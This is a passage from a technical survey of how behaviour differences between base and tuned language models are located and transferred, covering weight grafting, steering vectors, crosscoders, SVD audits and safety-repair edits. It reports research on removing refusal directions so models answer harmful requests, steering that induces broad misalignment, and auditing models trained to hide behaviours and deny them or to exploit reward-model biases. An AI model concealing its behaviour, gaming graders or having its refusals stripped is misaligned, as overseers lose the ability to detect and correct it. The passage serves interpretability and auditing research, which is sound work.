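Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from the largest model would share about two neurons, so even a 49% overlap reflects real agreement. But this agreement falls as the models grow, and these models are small by current standards. In the 13B model, the estimate misses about half of the neurons that an exact test ranks in the top 1,000.

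The estimate fails when the combined effect of several changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a neuron is inactive in the recipient, and training changed both what it responds to and its output vector. The gradient for the output vector is zero because the neuron is inactive, and the gradient for the gate and up weights is computed with the old output vector. The estimate therefore leaves out the effect of making both changes together, which may be most of what training did. Sun and colleagues use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then graft the top ones to measure their effects exactly.

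### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, Sun and colleagues compared the top-ranked components from Weight Patching and cross-model activation patching, using the same anchor for both. Activation patching favoured middle-layer attention heads and some nearby neurons, while Weight Patching favoured early-layer neurons. They describe the overlap between the two lists as limited, which they expected. On their account, early neurons carry the change that training made, and middle-layer heads collect the resulting signal and pass it on.

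Interventions on the capital-letters task support the account. Switching off a few of the heads that activation patching had found badly harmed performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it, so they are necessary for the task but don't create the signal. Switching off the early neurons that Weight Patching had found did more harm, and restoring them recovered much more of the performance. The important heads also attend far more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model, as expected of components that relay information.

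Sun and colleagues then worked backwards from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supply them. In all three Llama models, about 35% of these neurons, on average over the 20 heads, were also among those they had found directly with Weight Patching. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the tracing also multiplies weight differences by gradients of the same anchor score. The two lists would probably overlap somewhat even if the account were wrong.

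Grafting single components also favours early layers, largely regardless of where training made its changes, because a grafted component still receives its input from the recipient's lower layers. Suppose that training taught an early neuron to produce a new signal and a late neuron to respond to it. Grafting only the late neuron has no effect because the signal never arrives, even though training changed both neurons. Components near the bottom of the network avoid this problem because their inputs are almost the same in both models. Activation patching instead favours late components, so the true distribution of changes could lie between the two methods' results.

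Grafting many components together reduces the problem. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models, the models regained a substantial part of their instruction-following, and the sets chosen by Weight Patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. This is their most useful comparison for editing the recipient's weights, because it measures whether the model follows the instruction instead of how close it comes to the anchor. The same scores can also guide merging several tuned models.

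An edit would probably have to change several early neurons together, because no single neuron accounts for the behaviour, but switching off a fairly small set causes a sudden collapse. When the researchers ranked neurons by grafting only one set of weights at a time, the gate weights and the up weights each reproduced much of the full ranking, while the output vectors reproduced it far less well. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly what these neurons respond to. Chen and colleagues' safety-tuned donors could not have changed in this way, because (IA)³ can only turn a neuron's existing response up or down.

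The neurons are also fairly specific to each instruction. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one task, the recovery was usually strongest on that task and only partial on the other five.

### Grafting at chosen tokens

Weight Patching uses the donor's weights for a component at every token. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) lets the mask change from one token to the next, so *γ* becomes *γ*(*t*). The model processes one token at a time. Before each token, the program loads the donor's weights for the chosen components, and afterwards it restores the recipient's weights. The keys and values computed at each token stay in memory, so later tokens can use what the donor's weights produced earlier.

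Activation patching replaces the residual stream at some layer, which also erases what earlier layers wrote to it. Grafting was designed to avoid this weakness by leaving the existing stream in place and changing only the next computation on it.

Nief and colleagues used the method to study how models recall facts learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-1.1-2B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 XL) on about 10,000 short texts describing 1,000 invented film casts. A typical test prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the model has to name the co-star. The untuned version of each model is the recipient of the copied weights.

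They first swapped all the weights at some tokens and none at the others. Using the donor's weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the donor's performance. In some models and sentence forms, one of the two places was enough. The name alone can be enough if the donor's weights add the co-star to the representation of the actor and the recipient's own weights can retrieve it from there. The last token alone can be enough if the donor's weights can retrieve the co-star from the representation of the actor that the recipient's weights produce. This second route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

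These grafts show that the two places are sufficient, but other tokens might work just as well. To test this, the researchers used the donor's weights everywhere except at the name and the last token. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero, about the same as for the untuned model. So the donor's weights are necessary in at least one of the two places, though not always in both, since one sometimes works alone. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with the donor's weights everywhere except at the last token, so that model can probably retrieve the fact at some token between the name and the last token and pass it on.

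The pattern was similar with invented actors and with real films whose casts the researchers had shuffled. It also appeared when the last word was neither a preposition nor part of the phrase that states the relation. A trial with twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films showed the same pattern, though each route was weaker by itself.

The scoring is lenient, however. An answer counts as correct if the right name's first token is among the model's five most probable next tokens. In one example, with the donor's weights only at Gemma's last token, the model gave "John" a probability of 0.90 and the correct "Uta" only 0.008, but the answer counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. Under stricter scoring, the overall pattern held, but each single route looked weaker.

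Nief and colleagues then grafted separate parts of the layers at the last token into a sibling model that had learned the same sentence forms but not the tested facts. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output weights and the MLPs in the last quarter of the network restored most of the performance. Grafting the MLPs alone did clearly worse.

This places fact retrieval late in the network, while Sun and colleagues found formatting rules early. Both the tasks and the grafts differ. Here many layers were copied together into a recipient that already had suitable attention, so the late components received the input they needed. It would have been hard to find those components by grafting them one at a time into a base model.

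For a behaviour such as refusal, a token-by-token graft could show whether the donor's weights matter while the model processes the harmful request or when it begins to answer. It couldn't be used as a finished edit, because the weights have to change during the run.

### Sliding a block of layers along the network

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied much larger pieces. They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters per model. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason through problems at length. They copied weights from the reasoning model (the donor) into the instruction-tuned model (the recipient).

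To choose the layers, they measured how similar the activations at each point in a model are to those at every other point, then used a method from brain imaging to reduce these similarities to one coordinate per layer. Using 87 mathematics problems as input, they selected the consecutive layers whose coordinates differed most between the base and the reasoning model. These layers covered 15% to 35% of the network. They copied every weight in those layers into the recipient and did no further training.

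Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a harder mathematics competition. These gains alone would not show that the chosen layers are special, because any block from a reasoning model might help. Lee and colleagues therefore slid a block of the same width along the network, two layers at a time, and measured accuracy at each position. Every graft in a series uses the same donor and replaces the same number of layers, and nearly all create two joins between the models, so the damage from splicing is roughly constant. Differences in accuracy therefore depend on where the block sits.

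Copying blocks that did not overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average, and accuracy rose steadily with the overlap. The chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight. Recipients of the chosen block still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for recipients of blocks that did not overlap it.

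Splicing itself harms the model, so comparing a graft only with the untouched recipient can understate what the copied layers contribute. In the 3B Ministral model, grafting the chosen block gave accuracy on the 87 problems that was 3.9 points higher than the ungrafted model's, but 12.5 points higher than that of grafts at the other positions.

The size of the weight change was again a poor guide. Across layers, it barely correlated with the measure used to choose the block (median correlation −0.014), and blocks centred on the layers whose weights had changed most did worse than the chosen block in all 18 comparisons. Panigrahi and colleagues had found the same for individual weights in a far smaller model.

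Sliding the block doesn't show how much of the donor's ability it contains. Lee and colleagues also tested the grafts on 413 problems they hadn't used to choose the layers. The recovery fractions below follow from the accuracies they report.

| Model set | Recipient | With graft | Donor | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 1.29 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% | – |
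| Ministral 14B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | – |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 0.21 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 0.10 |

In the three sets where the donor is clearly better than the recipient, the graft closes between a tenth and a fifth of the gap. In two other sets the donor does worse, so there is no gap to close, and in Ministral 3B the gap is too small for the fraction to mean much. Grafting the chosen layers works better than grafting the same number of other layers, but most of the donor's advantage must depend on other weights or on the layers working together.

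Sliding also doesn't show what kind of change the block brings. The grafted models wrote longer solutions on average, which could raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. To check this, the researchers made five ungrafted recipients keep writing by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped too soon. This did not consistently reproduce the gains, although in two Ministral models the shorter of the two forced lengths did slightly better than the graft on the 87 problems.

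Lee and colleagues also followed the change through training in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published intermediate versions. They grafted layers 8 to 14 from each of eight stages of reasoning training into the base model. The average gain on the 87 problems was 0.4 points with the earliest version and 14.6 with the version from step 20,000, but only 6.9 and 8.0 with the last two. Results varied widely between runs, but the finished model isn't necessarily the best donor for a partial graft. One possible reason is that later training makes these layers depend more on changes in the rest of the network.

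A final experiment copied layers in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a version of it with further training in medicine. Copying UltraMedical's layers 13 to 18 into the original model raised that model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. UltraMedical itself scored 73.0%, so six of the 32 layers closed about two thirds of the gap. Copying the original model's layers 13 to 18 into UltraMedical did not lower its accuracy, which was 73.8% afterwards. UltraMedical's six layers are therefore enough to transfer much of the medical skill, but UltraMedical keeps the skill without them, so other layers must be able to support the same answers.

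## Can the difference be captured as a direction or feature instead of a component?

Neurons, heads and layers are convenient units to copy, but training can spread a behaviour across many of them. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from activation shifts across all the MLP neurons.

A change spread across many neurons can still have a simple result, because the neurons' contributions to the residual stream add up to a single vector. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each add 0.01 along one shared direction and 0.1 in a random direction. The shared parts add up to 100, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a vector of length about 10. The total therefore points almost exactly along the shared direction, even though no single neuron matters much. Reproducing the effect by patching would require thousands of these neurons, but a single steering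 vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, could do the same.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest estimate of such a direction is the mean difference between the two models' activations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, run both models on the same prompts and subtract one residual stream from the other at each token. They average the result within each prompt and then across prompts, so that long prompts don't count for more:

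*v* = (1/*N*) Σ over prompts [ mean over tokens of (*h* in the donor − *h* in the recipient) ]

Here *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and *N* is the number of prompts. To test the direction, a researcher adds it to the recipient while it runs:

*h* (steered) = *h* (recipient) + *αv*

The strength *α* is 1 when the researcher adds exactly the average shift. Cao and colleagues mostly used 3. Their tuned model was the misaligned one, and adding its vector made the original model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. The effect grew with *α* at first, then declined as the text degenerated. Success at three times the average shift shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the average shift from training would be enough.

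Subtraction removes only what the two models have in common. Cao and colleagues point out that, along with the behaviour of interest, it keeps every other change that training made. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* finds that these changes include traces of what the training data was about. Adding vectors at several layers also counts part of the change twice, because the difference at layer 20, for example, already includes whatever layer 19 passed on.

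Averaging can also miss the part of the change that matters. The clearest evidence comes from image and video generators rather than language models. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied eight generators tuned by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They added the mean differences to the untuned originals, measuring each layer's difference with the earlier vectors already in place to avoid double counting. This recovered 12% to 79% of the gain in reward. They then used gradient descent to fit vectors that made the original model's output match the tuned model's. The fitted vectors recovered 90% to 112% of the gain, even though they did not vary by prompt or token.

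The mean differences worked less well than the fitted vectors for two reasons. In a model tuned to produce images that people prefer, the mean difference had nearly the right direction but was too short. Lengthening it raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. In a model tuned to draw requested words correctly, the direction was wrong. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the mean difference kept 96% of their gain. So if a mean-difference vector fails in the recipient, another constant vector may still work.

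As with the masks that Panigrahi and colleagues learned, though, a fitted vector need not match the change that the donor's training made.

One constant vector can improve the lettering of every requested phrase because the original model's later layers combine it with what they have computed from the prompt. Meral and colleagues tested this by giving the image tokens text information from an unsteered copy of the model, and most of the gain disappeared.

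Refusal vectors in language models seem to work in a similar way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that these vectors mainly change what attention heads copy from other tokens, rather than which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%. Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect, so an edit based on a direction could be smaller than the full vector.

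### Which directions carry over after post-training

A direction can also be found within one model by comparing two kinds of prompt. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives a refusal direction, and subtracting the average on false statements from the average on true ones gives a truthfulness direction. Changes that training made equally to all prompts, such as a new tone, cancel out. Du and colleagues extracted both directions from Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT version of it and the fully tuned Instruct version, then tried each model's directions in the others.

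The truthfulness direction was almost the same in the base and tuned models. A classifier built from the base model's direction distinguished true from false statements in the Instruct model's activations about as well as one built from the Instruct model's own direction, with a difference of less than four percentage points on each of six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the tuned models' "true" and "false" answers as effectively as using their own directions.

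Refusal did not carry over as well. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity to the tuned models' directions, meaning they point in quite different ways. Du and colleagues tried to suppress refusals of harmful requests by removing a direction from the activations, and to cause refusals of harmless requests by adding it. The table shows the share of 100 prompts of each kind that the model refused before and after.

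| Model steered | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

The base direction has almost no effect in the Instruct model, but it does make the SFT model refuse harmless requests. Experiments on Qwen and Gemma pairs also showed limited transfer from base to tuned models. The scoring is crude because it only checks for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of an answer.

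One possible reason is that the base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts. Its "refusal direction" may therefore mostly represent the topic of a request, whereas in the Instruct model the same contrast also separates refusing from complying.

Editing an untuned recipient requires transfer in the opposite direction, from the tuned model to the base model. Du and colleagues report that refusal directions transfer this way, which agrees with earlier work they cite. Factual knowledge showed the reverse pattern in their patching experiments, so whether a transfer works depends on the behaviour as well as on how closely the models are related. For reasoning, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained in one model often keep part of their effect in a closely related model.

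### One dictionary for two models

A mean difference merges everything that training changed into one vector. Researchers who want to separate the changes often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally corresponds to one concept. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once.

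A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength *fⱼ* for each latent *j*. It then uses these strengths to rebuild the two activations with separate directions:

*h* (base) ≈ Σ *fⱼ dⱼ* (base) + constant

*h* (chat) ≈ Σ *fⱼ dⱼ* (chat) + constant

Comparing the lengths of a latent's base and chat directions often fails to show what chat training added. The comparison relies on the length of *dⱼ* (base) shrinking to zero when a concept exists only in the chat model, because the crosscoder then needs no base direction for it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with crosscoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder marked 3,176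 latents as chat-only, but most of them represented something that the base model also had.

The cause is the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents low. For each latent it charges

*fⱼ* × (length of *dⱼ* (base) + length of *dⱼ* (chat))

This produces two artefacts, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. In a simplified case, a concept contributes an amount *c* to an activation, the crosscoder reconstructs that amount as *x*, and training minimises (*c* − *x*)² + 0.4*x*. The best choice is *x* = *c* − 0.2, or zero if *c* is below 0.2. If the concept contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs it as 0.8 in the chat model and exactly zero in the base, so it appears to be unique to the chat model.

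Latent decoupling happens because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept once or twice. It can use one latent with a direction in each model, or a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same text. In both cases the total penalty is *f* times the sum of the lengths of the two directions. A shared concept can therefore appear as two model-specific ones.

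Minder and colleagues detected both artefacts with a check they call latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they computed how much of its chat direction would best fit the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the check to the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the rebuilt part reveals decoupling.

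They fixed this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short base direction towards zero. The limit on active latents also discourages the crosscoder from representing a shared concept twice, since that would use two of them. Most chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the check, and they were also easier to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and another to false statements by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas.

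### Do the tuned-only features carry the behaviour?

Minder and colleagues then added sets of chat-specific latents to the base model's activations:

*h* (hybrid) = *h* (base) + Σ *fⱼ dⱼ* (chat), summed over the chosen latents

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, not the base model. The experiment therefore tests whether the latents supply what the chat model's upper layers need, not whether an otherwise unchanged base model would behave like the chat model.

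They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. The starting gap was the KL divergence with unmodified base activations. The table shows how much of that gap each addition closed with the BatchTopK crosscoder, averaged over 512 conversations.

| Latents added | Whole answer | First nine tokens scored |
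|---|---|---|
| All | 59% | 78% |
| More chat-specific half of the top 3,176 | – | 50% |
| Less chat-specific half of the top 3,176 | – | 6% |

The difference between the two halves is good evidence that direction lengths are meaningful in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 version, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the others until the researchers re-ranked the latents by latent scaling.

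However, the crosscoder's dictionary doesn't capture much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it could. Position also matters, since copying the full chat activations only at template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. The method also can't distinguish a concept that training created from an existing one that is now active in new situations.

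A simpler dictionary may do better. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the chat activations minus the base activations, so it only had to represent what differed. It closed 88% of the gap in the same kind of test, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, also steered the base model itself. They chose a point in a refusal where the chat model's next word was "you", while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding a single latent from their dictionary made the base model predict "you" and halved the KL divergence at that token. This tests the latent directly in the base model, but only on one token of one answer. They also concluded that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways, and that comparing versions closer together in training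 would help.

A crosscoder gives each model its own directions, so it does not need matching neurons. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, but recommends it only as a first step, with findings that other tests must confirm.

### A base model steered by its reasoning descendant

Having the right directions may not be enough if the recipient lacks the signal for when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, separated these two parts in nine pairs of models. Each pair has a base model and a thinking model, which works through problems at length before answering. The method has three stages:

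1. Average the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and train a very small SAE on them. Its 5 to 15 latents serve as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else.
2. Find the tokens where the two models predict different next words. For each category, fit a vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's word. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength.
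3. Let the base model write while the thinking model reads along. If both predict the same next token, do nothing. If they disagree, use the thinking model's activations to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model.

For the four donors trained by RL, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on mathematics problems. The paper reports an average of 11% for donors trained to imitate another model's written reasoning (distillation). That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5% in its results. The recovery fractions below are for the three donors with 32 billion parameters, which share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

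| Donor | Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 (competition problems) | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 0.94 | 0.60 | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 0.29 | 0.14 | 22.7% |

Some of the highest recovery fractions come from pairs with small gaps. The smallest RL pair recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500, but its donor scored only 36.6% against the base model's 27.3%.

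Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on two of the RL pairs, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs.

| Change to the method | 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| Random category at each steered token | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

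The fitted directions matter, and so does choosing the right one at the right moment. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their fitting method may instead work less well for distilled models.

The hybrid needs the donor for every token it generates. The donor's prediction determines whether to steer, and its activations determine which vector to use. The donor's predictions were also the training target for the vectors and their strengths. This division resembles the one between neurons E and L, where the recipient could already produce a refusal but lacked the signal to start one. The hybrid is therefore evidence about what the donor learned in training, but a lasting edit would have to build such a signal into the recipient.

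### Keeping one direction of a weight change

A weight difference already contains such a signal. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the difference Δ*W* between two versions of a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, so that its effect on an input *x* is

Δ*W x* = Σ *σₖ* (*qₖ* · *x*) *pₖ*

Each part measures the input along one direction *qₖ* and adds a multiple of another direction, *pₖ*, to the output. The singular value *σₖ* sets the part's size. Each part is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the largest parts of a fine-tuning update correspond to newly learned behaviours.

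*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses the most extreme version of this approach, keeping only the largest part of each matrix's difference. The paper tests the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Developers first trained each model to have one of these behaviours, then trained it not to admit this when asked.

In many of these models, nearly all of each update lies in one or two directions. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* measures this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A matrix with only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and most matrices in the post's example scored between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the direction with the largest singular value held the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones held the training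 to conceal it. Their results fit this guess but don't confirm it.

They gave each reduced model 15 prompts, such as one inviting it to confess an unusual habit. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a trial succeeded if any guess was correct. Trials succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time for models that had learned it from example conversations.

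Truncation may still have preserved the behaviour in the second group. The test relies mostly on confession, and those models had confessed only 10.5% of the time even before the concealment training, compared with 59% for the first group. The post also reports that the second group's weight changes were less concentrated in one direction, which could make the two kinds of training harder to separate.

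All the AuditBench models used LoRA, which restricts updates to a small number of directions, so full fine-tuning may give different results. The method also did poorly on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in how another model scores answers. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three biases with two or three directions. An aligned chat model has also learned many things at once, so the largest part of its weight change could encode a new answer format instead of refusal.

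## How is a located difference turned into a lasting edit?

Patching needs both models in memory at every token. Storing the donor's activations in advance would not avoid this, because the activations depend on the text. A lasting edit has to change how the recipient behaves without the donor, including on text neither model has processed.

Some edits copy weights from the donor. Others write a steering vector into the recipient's weights, or apply a rule that researchers learned by studying a donor but can now use without one.

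### Adding the whole weight difference

The simplest edit doesn't locate anything. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed task arithmetic, which takes the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor and adds it to another model:

*θ*(edited) = *θ*(recipient) + *λ* (*θ*(tuned) − *θ*(ancestor))

*λ* sets the strength of the edit. If the recipient is the ancestor and *λ* is 1, the result is the tuned model. The method is more useful when the recipient is another descendant of the same ancestor, such as a medically trained model that lacks the refusals of its safety-tuned sibling.

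Adding the whole difference also adds every confounded change, and the two descendants may have changed the same weights in conflicting ways. Later methods therefore keep only part of the difference. TIES trims it, while DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Neither method checks what a weight does before keeping or dropping it. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, found that DARE's enlargement can make a model's performance collapse, as it did when DARE kept only 1% of the entries and multiplied them by 100.

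### Restoring damaged safety weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can weaken the model's refusals. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repairs the customised model by copying in weights derived from the aligned model that the customer started with. Safety training and customisation both used LoRA, so the method only has to compare two small updates to the same frozen weights.

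1. Exaggerate the donor. If *W₀* is the LoRA update after supervised fine-tuning and *Wₐ* the update after preference training, the new donor is *Wₐ* + 0.9(*Wₐ* − *W₀*). This is task arithmetic applied to the safety difference.
2. Find the entries that matter for safety. For each layer, compute a simpler version of the donor's update that best reproduces its outputs on safety examples, and select the largest 20% of its entries. Yi and colleagues call these entries neurons, although they are positions in the LoRA matrices rather than MLP neurons.
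3. Measure how similar the selected entries are in donor and recipient, layer by layer. A random draw then picks the layers to repair, favouring those where the two models differ most.
4. Copy the donor's selected entries into those layers and leave the recipient's other entries alone.

In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, most of which taught it to judge whether film reviews were positive. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 56.6% of harmful requests. The repair reduced this to 20.4%, and accuracy on the reviews went from 94.8% to 95.2%. The repair also reduced unsafe answers in Mistral-7B (53.1% to 18.4%) and, to a lesser extent, in Qwen2-7B (56.3% to 36.4%).

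The table compares it with other defences, averaged over training sets in which 1% to 30% of the examples were harmful.

| Method | When it acts | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% | 94.8% |
| Vaccine | before customisation | 61.9% | 95.0% |
| ConstrainedSFT | during customisation | 52.7% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | during customisation | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| SafeLoRA | after customisation | 53.1% | 94.0% |
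| NLSR | after customisation | 22.8% | 95.1% |

NLSR is clearly the best of these, but the comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, giving the customised model another round of safety training.

Choosing the right entries matters, but copying randomly chosen ones also reduced unsafe answers, from 56.6% to 46.1%, over a quarter of the full method's reduction. Exaggerating the donor matters even more. On a news-classification task, copying from the ordinary aligned model reduced unsafe answers from 55.7% to 44.4%, and copying from the exaggerated one reduced them to 29.9%. On school mathematics the figures were 53.2%, 41.5% and 25.1%. More than half of the improvement came from exaggerating the donor, which made it safer than any model the researchers had trained. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports unsafe-answer rates of 19.7% and 15.4% for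 the full method on the same two tasks.

The repair can't be much better than the donor's training. When the donor had learned from example answers but had no preference training, unsafe answers fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

### Copying channels chosen by activation

Jin and colleagues' method, ACT, uses activations to choose which weights to copy. It compares the donor and recipient by channel, where a channel is one number in the output of a weight matrix, computed by one row of the matrix. ACT runs both models on the same examples, averages the absolute difference in each channel over the answer tokens, and selects the channels with the largest averages. It then moves only the recipient's rows for those channels part of the way towards the donor's values, with a strength *λ* below 1.

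In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues tried to restore an ability that specialised training had damaged. The recipient was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is good at mathematics but bad at science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. The donor was the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They selected the top 1% of channels for science in each of nine languages, which together covered 4.73% of the parameters. In a second version, they copied more channels and then briefly trained the whole model on 1,500 examples for each combination of language and subject.

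| Model | Mathematics (English, Chinese) | Science (nine languages) | Recovery fraction, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 88.2% | 12.3% | 0 |
| Donor | 78.0% | 25.5% | 1 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.6% | 13.4% | 0.08 |
| ACT, copying only | 87.4% | 16.0% | 0.28 |
| Training only | 81.2% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| Task arithmetic, then training | 84.0% | 17.1% | 0.36 |
| ACT, then training | 85.0% | 19.2% | 0.52 |

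Copying the chosen channels recovered almost as much science performance as training did and reduced mathematics performance much less. Combining the two worked best, probably because training lets the other weights adapt to the copied ones. The combined method is no longer a small edit, because training updates every parameter.

It is less clear which ability the edit restored. The science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The donor scored no better than that, and the recipient scored far worse, which suggests that the recipient often failed to give an answer in the required form. The edit may have restored the ability to answer in that form in these languages, rather than any knowledge of science. The selected channels fit this reading because they depend more on language than on subject. The channels for Arabic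 science overlapped 81% with those for Arabic mathematics, but only 26.5% with those for English science.

Selection also made little difference when the models were more alike. When Jin and colleagues merged three specialised versions of Llama-2-13B, ACT averaged 41.8% across mathematics, science and code, against 41.6% for plain task arithmetic. ACT did best when it selected 90% of the channels for each ability.

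### Writing a steering vector into the weights

A steering vector contains much less information than a set of donor weights. Adding the vector at every token needs no second model but affects harmless requests as much as harmful ones. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the vector into small changes to individual attention heads and MLP neurons.

They compute a vector *v* for the attention block and the MLP block of each layer, by subtracting the block's average output in answers without the desired behaviour from its average in answers with it. Each component's output weights *W* then change by

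Δ*W* = *s* *v̂* *k̂*ᵀ

Here *v̂* is the vector *v* scaled to length 1, and the edit can change the component's output only along this direction. The second direction, *k̂*, determines which inputs trigger the edit. It is *W*ᵀ*v* scaled to length 1, so the edit is strongest on inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along *v*.

The strength *s* depends on *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output:

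*s* = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − *ρα*, 0) / (*ρ*(1 − *α*))

The settings *ρ* and *α* control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.4, a component with *g* = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with *g* = 0.26 gets 0.2, and components with *g* between −0.2 and 0.2 don't change. A component that tends to write against *v* has a negative *g*, and the edit weakens that tendency.

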